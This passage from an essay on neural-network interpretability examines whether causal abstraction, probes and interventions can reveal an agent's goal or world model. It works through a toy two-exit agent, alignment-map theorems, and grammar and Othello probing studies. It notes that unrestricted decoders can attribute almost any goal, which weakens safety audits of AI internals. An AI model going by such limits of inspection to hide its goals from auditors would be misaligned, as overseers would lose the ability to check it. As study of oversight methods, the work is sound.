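A better response is to intervene. If the agent does not pursue the unnamed exit, then changing the activations that supposedly store it should not change where the agent goes in the way that changing a goal would. The usual framework for such tests is causal abstraction, which compares a network with an algorithm, meaning a set of variables and rules for computing them from one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the central condition as

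τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Networks rarely devote separate neurons to each variable, so researchers first re-describe the activations using an invertible function of a whole layer, called an alignment map (φ). Geiger and other collaborators had earlier introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such maps.

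1. Choose a layer, and decide which coordinates of φ(h) will stand for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base input and on a source input.
3. In the base run, replace the coordinates for one variable with their values from the source run. Convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the rest of the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

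Training adjusts φ to make the outputs agree as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of such replacements on held-out cases for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm for the two-exit agent has one internal variable, the exit. Design A, where the first bit is the exit and the second is noise, needs no re-description. Copying the first bit from the source run always sends the agent to the source run's exit, so the accuracy is 100%. In design B, copying either bit alone works half the time. But if φ replaces the first bit with the exclusive-or of the two bits and keeps the second, φ is invertible and copying the new first coordinate works every time.

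Unfortunately, the same map can also make A look like B. It turns A's memory, which holds the exit and the noise, into one that holds their exclusive-or and the noise, which is exactly what B stores. A researcher using this map could report that A encrypts its destination and decrypts it again while walking, and every intervention on the re-described memory would be consistent with that report. Flipping the raw bits distinguishes the two designs, but interventions can no longer distinguish them once the researcher may choose any map.

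### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Given a network that solves a task and an algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Every layer is injective.
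- At every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that makes it the network's clear first choice.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm, with a coordinate for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values from other runs, including runs that themselves had interventions. Distributed alignment search uses this kind of intervention.

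The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, a layer takes only countably many states before any intervention, while each coordinate is a real number, with uncountably many possible values. We can therefore choose φ so that each coordinate takes a different value for each of these states. Each coordinate then determines the whole state, and by injectivity a suitable function can recover from it any variable the algorithm has computed.

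An intervention mixes coordinates from several runs. If the resulting combination matches a state that already occurs, the network already gives the right output. Otherwise, the combination is new and φ is still undefined there. The combination determines the current value of every variable computed so far, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output. By the assumption about outputs and the continuity of the network, uncountably many activation states would lead the network to give that same output. Only countably many are already used, so φ⁻¹ can send the combination to an unused one. We can then match up the remaining points to make φ invertible everywhere.

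The map thus already contains the algorithm's answer to every possible intervention, and the network only has to turn a selected state into the matching output. By the standard of the waterfall test, the decoder did the computing. The construction also closely resembles Chalmers's cheating automaton, in which every component keeps a full record. Those records would soon need more space than the universe has, but here they fit into a single coordinate because a real number has infinitely many digits. On a real computer, a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the exact construction would eventually run out of distinct values. An alignment map may also mix a whole layer arbitrarily, which makes it the sort of global mapping that Chalmers warned about.

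"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right answers for the task, so the theorem doesn't imply that a chess network is also a tax program. In this respect the theorem is closer to Putnam's claim about automata with inputs than to the rock example. But seeking the north exit and seeking the south exit with a reversed map are two algorithms with the same behaviour, and if the assumptions hold, there is an alignment map for each of them. Looking inside the agent would not determine which goal it has unless something restricted the alignment maps.

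### Experiments with powerful maps

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. The simplest left the neurons unchanged. Linear maps could rotate or reflect a layer's activations, and non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

The main test used a task from psychology. The network receives four objects and has to decide whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers agree. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons learned to do this almost perfectly. One candidate algorithm computes both comparisons and then combines them. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network well in early layers and much less well in the third, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, it matched nearly perfectly in every layer.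 The comparisons therefore looked easier to find early in the network only when the maps were linear.

They then tried the same algorithm on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough.

I think the most convincing experiment is one in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. The condition "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)", but the two suggest different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate steps in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps matched the first formula's algorithm perfectly and the other algorithm only about 75% of the time. When they trained a network on the second formula instead,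 the other algorithm got about 65%. Non-linear maps nearly eliminated the difference in the first network and gave both algorithms perfect scores in the second. So the more powerful maps obscured a real distinction that linear maps could detect.

The results were much the same with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. In each test sentence, two people appear, one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm had a single internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names recur. Only the larger two of the four models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, ever learn the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly or almost perfectly to untrained versions of all four. The maps also matched it, less accurately than before training, to the fully trained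 models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which still fail at the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, even before then. Linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely, which is some reason to trust them more. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have contributed part of the solution.

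The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They also do not implement the algorithm under the definition of causal abstraction, which also requires the right output when nobody intervenes. If the base and source inputs were identical, the replacement would change nothing and an untrained model would give its usual unreliable answer. A high interchange-intervention accuracy can hide this failure, so researchers should always report the network's ordinary accuracy too.

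### Maps that exist but are hard to learn

One algorithm for the four-object task copies the first object and later computes the answer from the copy. Its accuracy stayed around 50% for all three kinds of map, no better than guessing, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues looked into why. When trained on the full set of 1.28 million interventions, the non-linear map stayed below 55% even on its training examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them. The information was apparently in the activations, but the map was too small to handle all of it. Distances between activations support this explanation. Two inputs agree on both comparisons if the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither, and the same is true of the second pair. In the first hidden layer, the closest two states from inputs that agreed were about 0.0006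 apart, on average over ten repetitions. The closest two from inputs that disagreed on a comparison were 0.011 apart, almost twenty times as far. By the third layer the ratio was about 45, compared with 2 in the raw inputs.

The network had therefore placed close together exactly those inputs it didn't need to distinguish. An ideal decoder can still tell them apart, because two points are distinct however close they are. Closeness makes this harder for a decoder of limited power, and to the extent that it causes the decoder to fail, the failure is evidence about what the network computes.

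Testing on new names made an even bigger difference. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used test names that never appeared in training, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model relied on something the model did with names in general.

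The result comes from one model and one task, so it does not establish that testing on new cases solves the problem. Such tests expose a decoder that has memorised its answers, but they can miss one that has learned to compute them. The decoder that always returned the unnamed exit, for example, generalised perfectly.

### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, but they do not think it refutes their account. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they are inclined to accept this as a minimal notion of implementation even when the class contains every translation. They think that explaining a system's behaviour is largely a matter of knowing how one could control it and what would happen if things were different, and that an unrestricted map provides this knowledge. With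 this map, a researcher can set one variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone, and be sure that the network will respond as the algorithm would.

Geiger and colleagues accept that some of these implementations explain very little. In one example, a circuit for the four-object task computes the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but never separately computes whether the second pair matches. A suitable translation turns it into the circuit that does. Most people would hesitate to say that the original circuit uses the second comparison. Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation is really about what makes a good explanation.

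Some see little more to ask of a decoder that matches a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to predict the rest. They may also want to know what a system will do after further training, or how it will handle a task with no sharp boundaries. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, either sameness or difference. If the child uses a general procedure, we should expect it to work for arrows pointing up and down as well. That prediction depends on the arrows affecting the same internal variables as the faces did. A decoder unrelated to how the system works gives no reason to expect that they will.

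Some evidence suggests that restricted maps help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others that used only linear maps. In that work, locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped to predict the model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, including cases where other methods could fail.

This seems a good account of why restrictions matter, but it makes the minimal notion less useful than it sounds. An unrestricted map does offer real control, but if the map already contains the algorithm's answers, overwriting the network's output would give much the same control. A safety auditor who asks about an agent's goal mostly wants to know what the agent will do in a building where nobody has tested it, and the unrestricted notion gives no guarantee about that.

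Geiger and colleagues are also too reassured by how hard the maps are to find. They write that reversible networks could not learn them. Such networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps in most of the other experiments, including some for models that had never been trained.

If maps need restricting, linear ones are an obvious choice, since later layers can easily use what a linear map can read. But linear maps sometimes miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which is not a linear arrangement. They expect the right restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

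Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps can miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers who train probes face the same trade-off and have proposed several remedies.

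## Which decoders should be allowed?

Most of the debate over which decoders to allow took place among researchers who study grammar in language models. Linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand, so researchers could check a probe's answers about, for example, each word's part of speech. The probes usually succeeded, but researchers disagreed about which successes should count. The rules they proposed also apply to goals.

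### Linear decoders only

The oldest rule allows only linear decoders. The last step of a typical classifier is linear, so the earlier layers have to arrange information in a form that a linear decoder can read. On this view, which goes back to Alain and Bengio, a linear probe measures how close the information is to that form.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies a version of this argument to transformers, using linear probes to test whether language models have inferred what type of opponent they face in a repeated game. The components of a transformer read its activations through linear projections, and the scores for the next word are a linear function of the final activations. So when the model picks its action, only linearly readable information can affect the choice. The paper also tried a probe with two hidden layers, and its performance fell much as the linear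 probe's did when the inference required more steps.

This argument is strong for the last layer but weaker for earlier ones, where many components apply a non-linear function after the linear projection. A component with just two suitable units can compute an exclusive-or, so a network can use information in its middle layers that no linear probe would find there.

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about brains. Many call a code "explicit" if a linear decoder can read it. A neuron roughly adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, so a linear decoder can read about as much as one more neuron could. The retina receives all the visual information the brain will get about whose face is in view, but it has no explicit code for the person's identity.

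In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a decoder can read some information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that a decoder may use information that the brain never uses, and that information can be easy to read without any part of the brain reading it. They prefer to link decoding to behaviour. For example, if people categorise a picture faster when its activity pattern lies further from the decoder's boundary between categories, the brain's own decision probably depends on something like that boundary. Brain scans have a further problem, because each measurement averages over many neurons, and no single neuron receives the decoder's input.

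The main objection to the linear rule is that networks may store some features non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite seven works as strong evidence that they do, and add that there was never much reason to expect all features to be linear, since networks compute non-linear functions. One could respond, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest, by treating the decoder family as a hypothesis about the format in which information is stored. Their example is a 2019 proposal that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree corresponds to the squared distance between their activations after a linear transformation. Later work found that a curved space might fit better. Under this approach, a failed linear probe rules out one format, but the information could still be stored in another.

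### The best decoder available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite rule. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between activations R and a linguistic label T. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss)

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complicated. Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They call this a false dichotomy because information theory doesn't distinguish the two.

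Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if a model gives different activations to different sentences, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, almost certainly meets this condition. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore measure how much a word's part of speech depends on its context, which is a fact about English and not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubt that probing for information makes sense as a science, and they call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

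Their experiments run into the same difficulty. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the languages BERT did no better than fastText, although BERT's activations determine the word and so cannot contain less information than its fastText vector. They attribute this to limited training data. So although they tried not to restrict the decoder, their results still depended on what a certain kind of network could learn from a certain number of examples.

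Hewitt and colleagues argue that probes shouldn't estimate mutual information. They point out that if we replaced each sentence with a unique serial number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with the grammar as BERT's activations do. BERT's activations are more useful because BERT has already partly extracted the grammar.

This seems right, and it is even clearer for goals, because an unrestricted decoder can read the exit left out of an agent's prompt as easily as the exit named in it.

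### Control tasks

A third approach allows powerful decoders but accounts for how much they could have learned by themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

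They tested this on the first contextual layer of ELMo, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real labels. But the largest one could learn almost any labels, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Researchers often restrained their probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably improve selectivity, but smaller hidden layers did.

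Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may make the word easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict both real and random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal decoder for random labels is a lookup table, so the rule favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memory. A more damaging problem is that the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels was substantially lower for a model with random weights than for a trained one. Subtracting the control score therefore removes part of what the trained network contributes.

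*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two language models. For two measures of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative throughout. The random labels were easier to decode because they depended only on the word, while the measures of sentence structure depend mostly on context. The negative scores therefore didn't mean that the models lacked information about sentence structure.

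### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures a decoder's complexity in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. A good decoder shortens the message, because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits to send. But Bob needs the decoder too, and sending it also takes bits.

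There are two ways to count that cost. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, specifying each only as precisely as necessary. In the online code, she never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob both train the same probe on them. She uses it to compress the next batch, then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

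L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(batch i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(batch i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the next one. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe will soon predict well and the message will be short.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). On the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe as it trains. On the first contextual layer, it left 55 and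 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

The code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy on the lowest layer was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but the code length was never shorter for the random labels. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers also depended on the random numbers used to start the training.

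This improves on raw accuracy, but it still depends on the choice of decoder. Alice and Bob must agree in advance on a kind of probe and on a training method or a prior over weights, and these determine which patterns have short codes. Hewitt and colleagues observe that assigning a penalty to each decoder is much like choosing the family V. A short code also shows only that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, not whether the network uses that information.

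Later in 2020, Pimentel and other collaborators proposed a compromise in which researchers report the best accuracy at every level of decoder complexity. Readers can then see whether a simple decoder can read a property or an elaborate one is needed. The full curve is more informative than any single point on it, but someone still has to decide how to measure complexity, and an auditor who needs a yes or no answer still has to choose one level of complexity.

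### Decoders that match the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose taking the decoder family from the network itself. To find out how much information a component could extract from the activations it receives, they build a probe with the same architecture as the component. This allows only linear decoders when the component is a linear final layer, but in effect allows any decoder when the component is powerful enough.

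They apply it to syntax trees, in which each word points to the word that it depends on. In a transformer, information passes between words only through attention heads. For each pair of words i and j, a head computes

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ(Q rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the activations of the two words, and K and Q are matrices that the head learned in training. The head turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe computes weights in the same way, but its own K and Q start out random and are trained on sentences with known trees. Its probability for a tree is the product of the weights of the tree's links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

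The paper estimates that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree, on average. From the best layer of each of three language models, the probe extracted the following:

| Model | Extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5 bits | 82% |

The probe extracted much less from an untrained transformer, so training had made most of this information accessible to the probe. A probe constrained to have K equal Q recovered only 23 bits. Some earlier syntax probes had a similar constraint, so they probably underestimated what attention heads could read.

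However, an attention head that could read syntax need not do so. When the researchers used the weights that BERT's own heads compute instead of training new ones, no head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree. Each head might read part of the tree, but the experiment does not show that. Pimentel and colleagues say that their method puts an upper bound on what a component extracts, and they consider the actual amount the more interesting question. They leave open how far the actual amount falls below the bound.

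### Information that the network uses

If the actual amount is what matters, the direct approach is to remove the information and see what happens. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

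Any damage to the activations might hurt performance, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the last step. If that restored performance, the missing property could account for the drop.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time when the word was visible in its input. Deleting information about twelve broad parts of speech reduced this to 61.9%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 89.7%. Deleting information about where phrases begin, or about where they end, slightly improved accuracy, although linear probes had found these boundaries with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property had essentially no correlation with how much deleting it affected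 BERT's accuracy.

The finding that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries seems to hold only when the network can see the word it is predicting. BERT was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT therefore seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

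Parts of speech also mattered much more for some words than for others. Accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on hidden nouns fell from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

The size of these effects depends heavily on how the information is removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six experiments. The original method had to delete hundreds of directions, and for two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property. LEACE, the minimal linear eraser, deleted only as many directions as there were labels. Random deletions then did almost no harm, but removing the property still did some.

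| Accuracy after removing | Original method | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT seems to use all three properties, but most of the large drop for grammatical relations came from unintended damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable.

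All these erasers are linear, as Elazar and colleagues stress, so the network may recover the property from what remains. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour does not prove the network didn't use the information, because the network may keep a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

### The rules applied to design B

In design B of the two-exit agent, the first memory bit is noise, and the two memory bits differ exactly when the exit is north. The linear rule therefore gives 0 bits of information about the exit, and the unrestricted rule gives 1 bit.

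A control task gives each of the four possible memories a random label, "north" or "south". A decoder with a product term can learn all 16 possible labellings, so its selectivity on design B is 100 − 100 = 0. A linear decoder can learn 14 of them perfectly and gets three memories out of four right in the other two, for an average accuracy of 96.9%. It gets 75% on the true exit in B, so its selectivity is −21.9 points. The test is of little use here because the labels of four memories are so easy to memorise. It makes both decoders look untrustworthy on design B, and even in design A, where the exit has its own bit, the linear decoder's selectivity is only 3.1 points.

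To measure description length, suppose that Alice wants to send Bob the exits from 1,000 episodes. Without the memories, this takes 1,000 bits. If both have the memories, they can keep a tally for each one. After a memory has occurred k times, they give probability (k+1)/(k+2) to its leading to the same exit as before. If each of the four memories occurs 250 times, the exits for each take log₂ 251, or about 8 bits, so design B takes about 32 bits in total. Design A needs a tally only for each value of the first bit, which takes about 18 bits. The exits therefore take only about 14 more bits to send in B than in A. Any other fixed labelling of the four memories would also take about 32 bits, so the short description does not show that the exit is special.

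The architectural bottleneck principle gives two answers, depending on what counts as a component. Since the agent walks to the correct exit, the stage that turns its memory into steps must be able to compute the exclusive-or, and a probe that copies the whole stage would recover the full bit. But if the stage is a small neural network, each unit in its first layer forms a weighted sum, and a probe that copies one such unit, with the usual output function, recovers none of it.

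Amnesic probing might stop before removing anything from B. Elazar and colleagues hold that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information. With a linear probe measured by log loss, we would therefore falsely conclude that B does not use the exit. If we instead remove the exit properly, by replacing the second bit with a fresh coin toss, the agent reaches the correct exit only half the time, as it should if it uses the exit. But replacing the first bit, which is pure noise by itself, does as much damage. By the paper's standard, there is no evidence of use when random damage hurts as much as the targeted removal. The control works in design A, because replacing a randomly chosen bit leaves the agent right 75% of the time, while replacing the exit bit leaves it right 50%.

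| Rule | Does B's memory hold the exit? |
|---|---|
| Linear decoders only | No |
| Best decoder available | Yes |
| Control tasks | Unclear, as neither decoder is selective |
| Description length | Yes, for about 14 bits more than in A |
| Architectural bottleneck | Yes for the whole stage, no for a single first-layer unit |
| Removal and behaviour | No with a linear eraser; with a full one, the agent fails but the control fails too |

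Some of these answers conflict because the rules measure different things. An unrestricted decoder shows whether the exit is encoded at all, description length shows how hard it is to learn to decode, and removal is meant to show whether the agent depends on it. The more worrying errors come from procedures that are meant to detect use but rely on a linear probe or eraser. They would lead us to conclude that B does not use its destination, even though B walks there every time.

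### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled which rule to use, so many now report results from more than one kind of decoder. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, train both linear probes and small neural networks for this reason. The probes predicted the next move of language models navigating a grid, where guessing among the four possible moves scores 0.25. On GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe scored 0.800 and the neural network 0.860. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they scored 0.503 and 0.621. The neural networks may have scored higher because the models store part of the information non-linearly, or because the networks worked out part of the answer themselves. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

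Where one reads can matter more than which probe one uses. Dimofte and colleagues trained these probes at points in the models' reasoning that they expected to be informative. When they tested the same linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B at random points instead, its score fell from 0.800 to 0.609.

Control tasks remain common, but researchers now tailor them to the shortcut they worry about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's chain of reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles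 whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes do no better than chance, while most of the real probes are almost perfect. It also checks that a non-linear probe leads to the same conclusion as a linear one. Researchers also still use description-length probing, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, reporting control baselines, and then testing any discovery by intervention. An intervention can remove information from the activations, or swap the part that the probe reads between two inputs, much as distributed alignment search does. On this view, a probe is mainly a quick way to find hypotheses to test.

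This seems sensible when a probe succeeds. If a linear probe beats a well-chosen control, and an intervention then changes behaviour as predicted, that is good evidence that the network uses the variable. The approach is less helpful when the simplest probe fails, as it would on design B, because then there is no hypothesis to test. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to judge a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

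## When does a network contain a model of its world?

Levine's drone, which sets a pizza down on a highway, has a harmless goal but a faulty map. Researchers look for such maps, or world models, with the same probes and interventions that others used for grammar. Like those others, they must choose which decoders to use, but they must also choose what the decoder should read. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for both choices.

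### A chain of functions

Their definition links four things:

world → observation → network state → model

An observation function, α, turns the state of the world, w, into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. A decoder, g, turns the activations into a state of the model. The network contains a world model if this gives the same result as applying some modelling function, φ, directly to the world:

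φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In the paper's example, the network controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, α is the camera, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan. φ maps the room to that position, as a person could by looking at the room. The network contains the model if g recovers the same position, at least approximately, from the activations.

The equation is trivial to satisfy unless both φ and g come from families of simple functions chosen in advance. Suppose g is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights picked at random. It produces a number for every state of the room, and we can define φ as the function that maps each state to that number. The equation then holds even though g is linear and the number is meaningless. Requiring φ to be simple rules this out.

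Restricting φ alone is not enough either. The robot's position is a simple fact about the room, but an unrestricted g could reconstruct the camera image from the activations and compute the position itself.

The usual families for g are single neurons, linear functions and small neural networks. The family for φ is harder to specify because nobody has a mathematical description of a real setting such as a living room. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague.

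Under this definition, a system can perform well without having a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they think it isn't helpful to say this program has a model of the game. The definition covers only the current state of the world, not what would happen if the system acted on it.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

Even with simple functions, a world model can be there for dull reasons, so the paper adds further conditions.

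A world model is **learned** if no equally simple decoder could read it from the raw input. This is a strict condition, because simple statistics of the input can already contain a lot of information about the world. For example, people write about capitals in similar ways and mention neighbouring places together, so counts of how often words appear near each other in a large body of text reflect geography before any network is trained on them. Simple linear compressions of such counts perform nearly as well on word analogies as GloVe, a well-known set of trained word vectors. A linear probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model, as one did in 2023, may therefore be recovering information that was already in the statistics of the text.

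Delayed observations can have the same effect. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. If a sensor records only the angle, the difference between two successive readings still gives a rough estimate of the speed. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state of a smooth system with n variables, up to a smooth change of coordinates. If a network's activations mirror the whole system, the series of readings it received may have already mirrored it.

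A world model is **emergent** if no simple decoder could read it from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a review unsurprisingly contains that sentiment in its inner layers. More interestingly, researchers in 2017 found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews.

A world model is **causal** if its state determines some aspect of what the network does. When the same researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The world model was therefore causal, but it was incomplete because the neuron did not determine each character.

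Finally, a world model is **local** if it works only for some states of the world. A 2021 study found that when a language model was tuned on descriptions of actions in a small domain, its activations tracked the results of those actions. There was no evidence that this tracking helped explain how the model handled other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

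### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had worked on the best-known test of these ideas, which uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the whole board.

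In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random Othello games, giving it only the sequences of moves and not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they rebuilt the training data without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

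They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, while probes with one hidden layer reduced this to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the best error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for those with a hidden layer. Since the hidden layer helped greatly only on the trained network, this is good evidence that the probes' accuracy there came mostly from what the network had learned, not from the probes themselves. They concluded that the network had a model of the board, encoded non-linearly.

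To test whether the network used this model, researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

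Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, their linear probes had an error rate of 9.1% at the earliest point they tested and 0.4% at the best. With the old labels, the error rate of their linear probes never fell below 25%.

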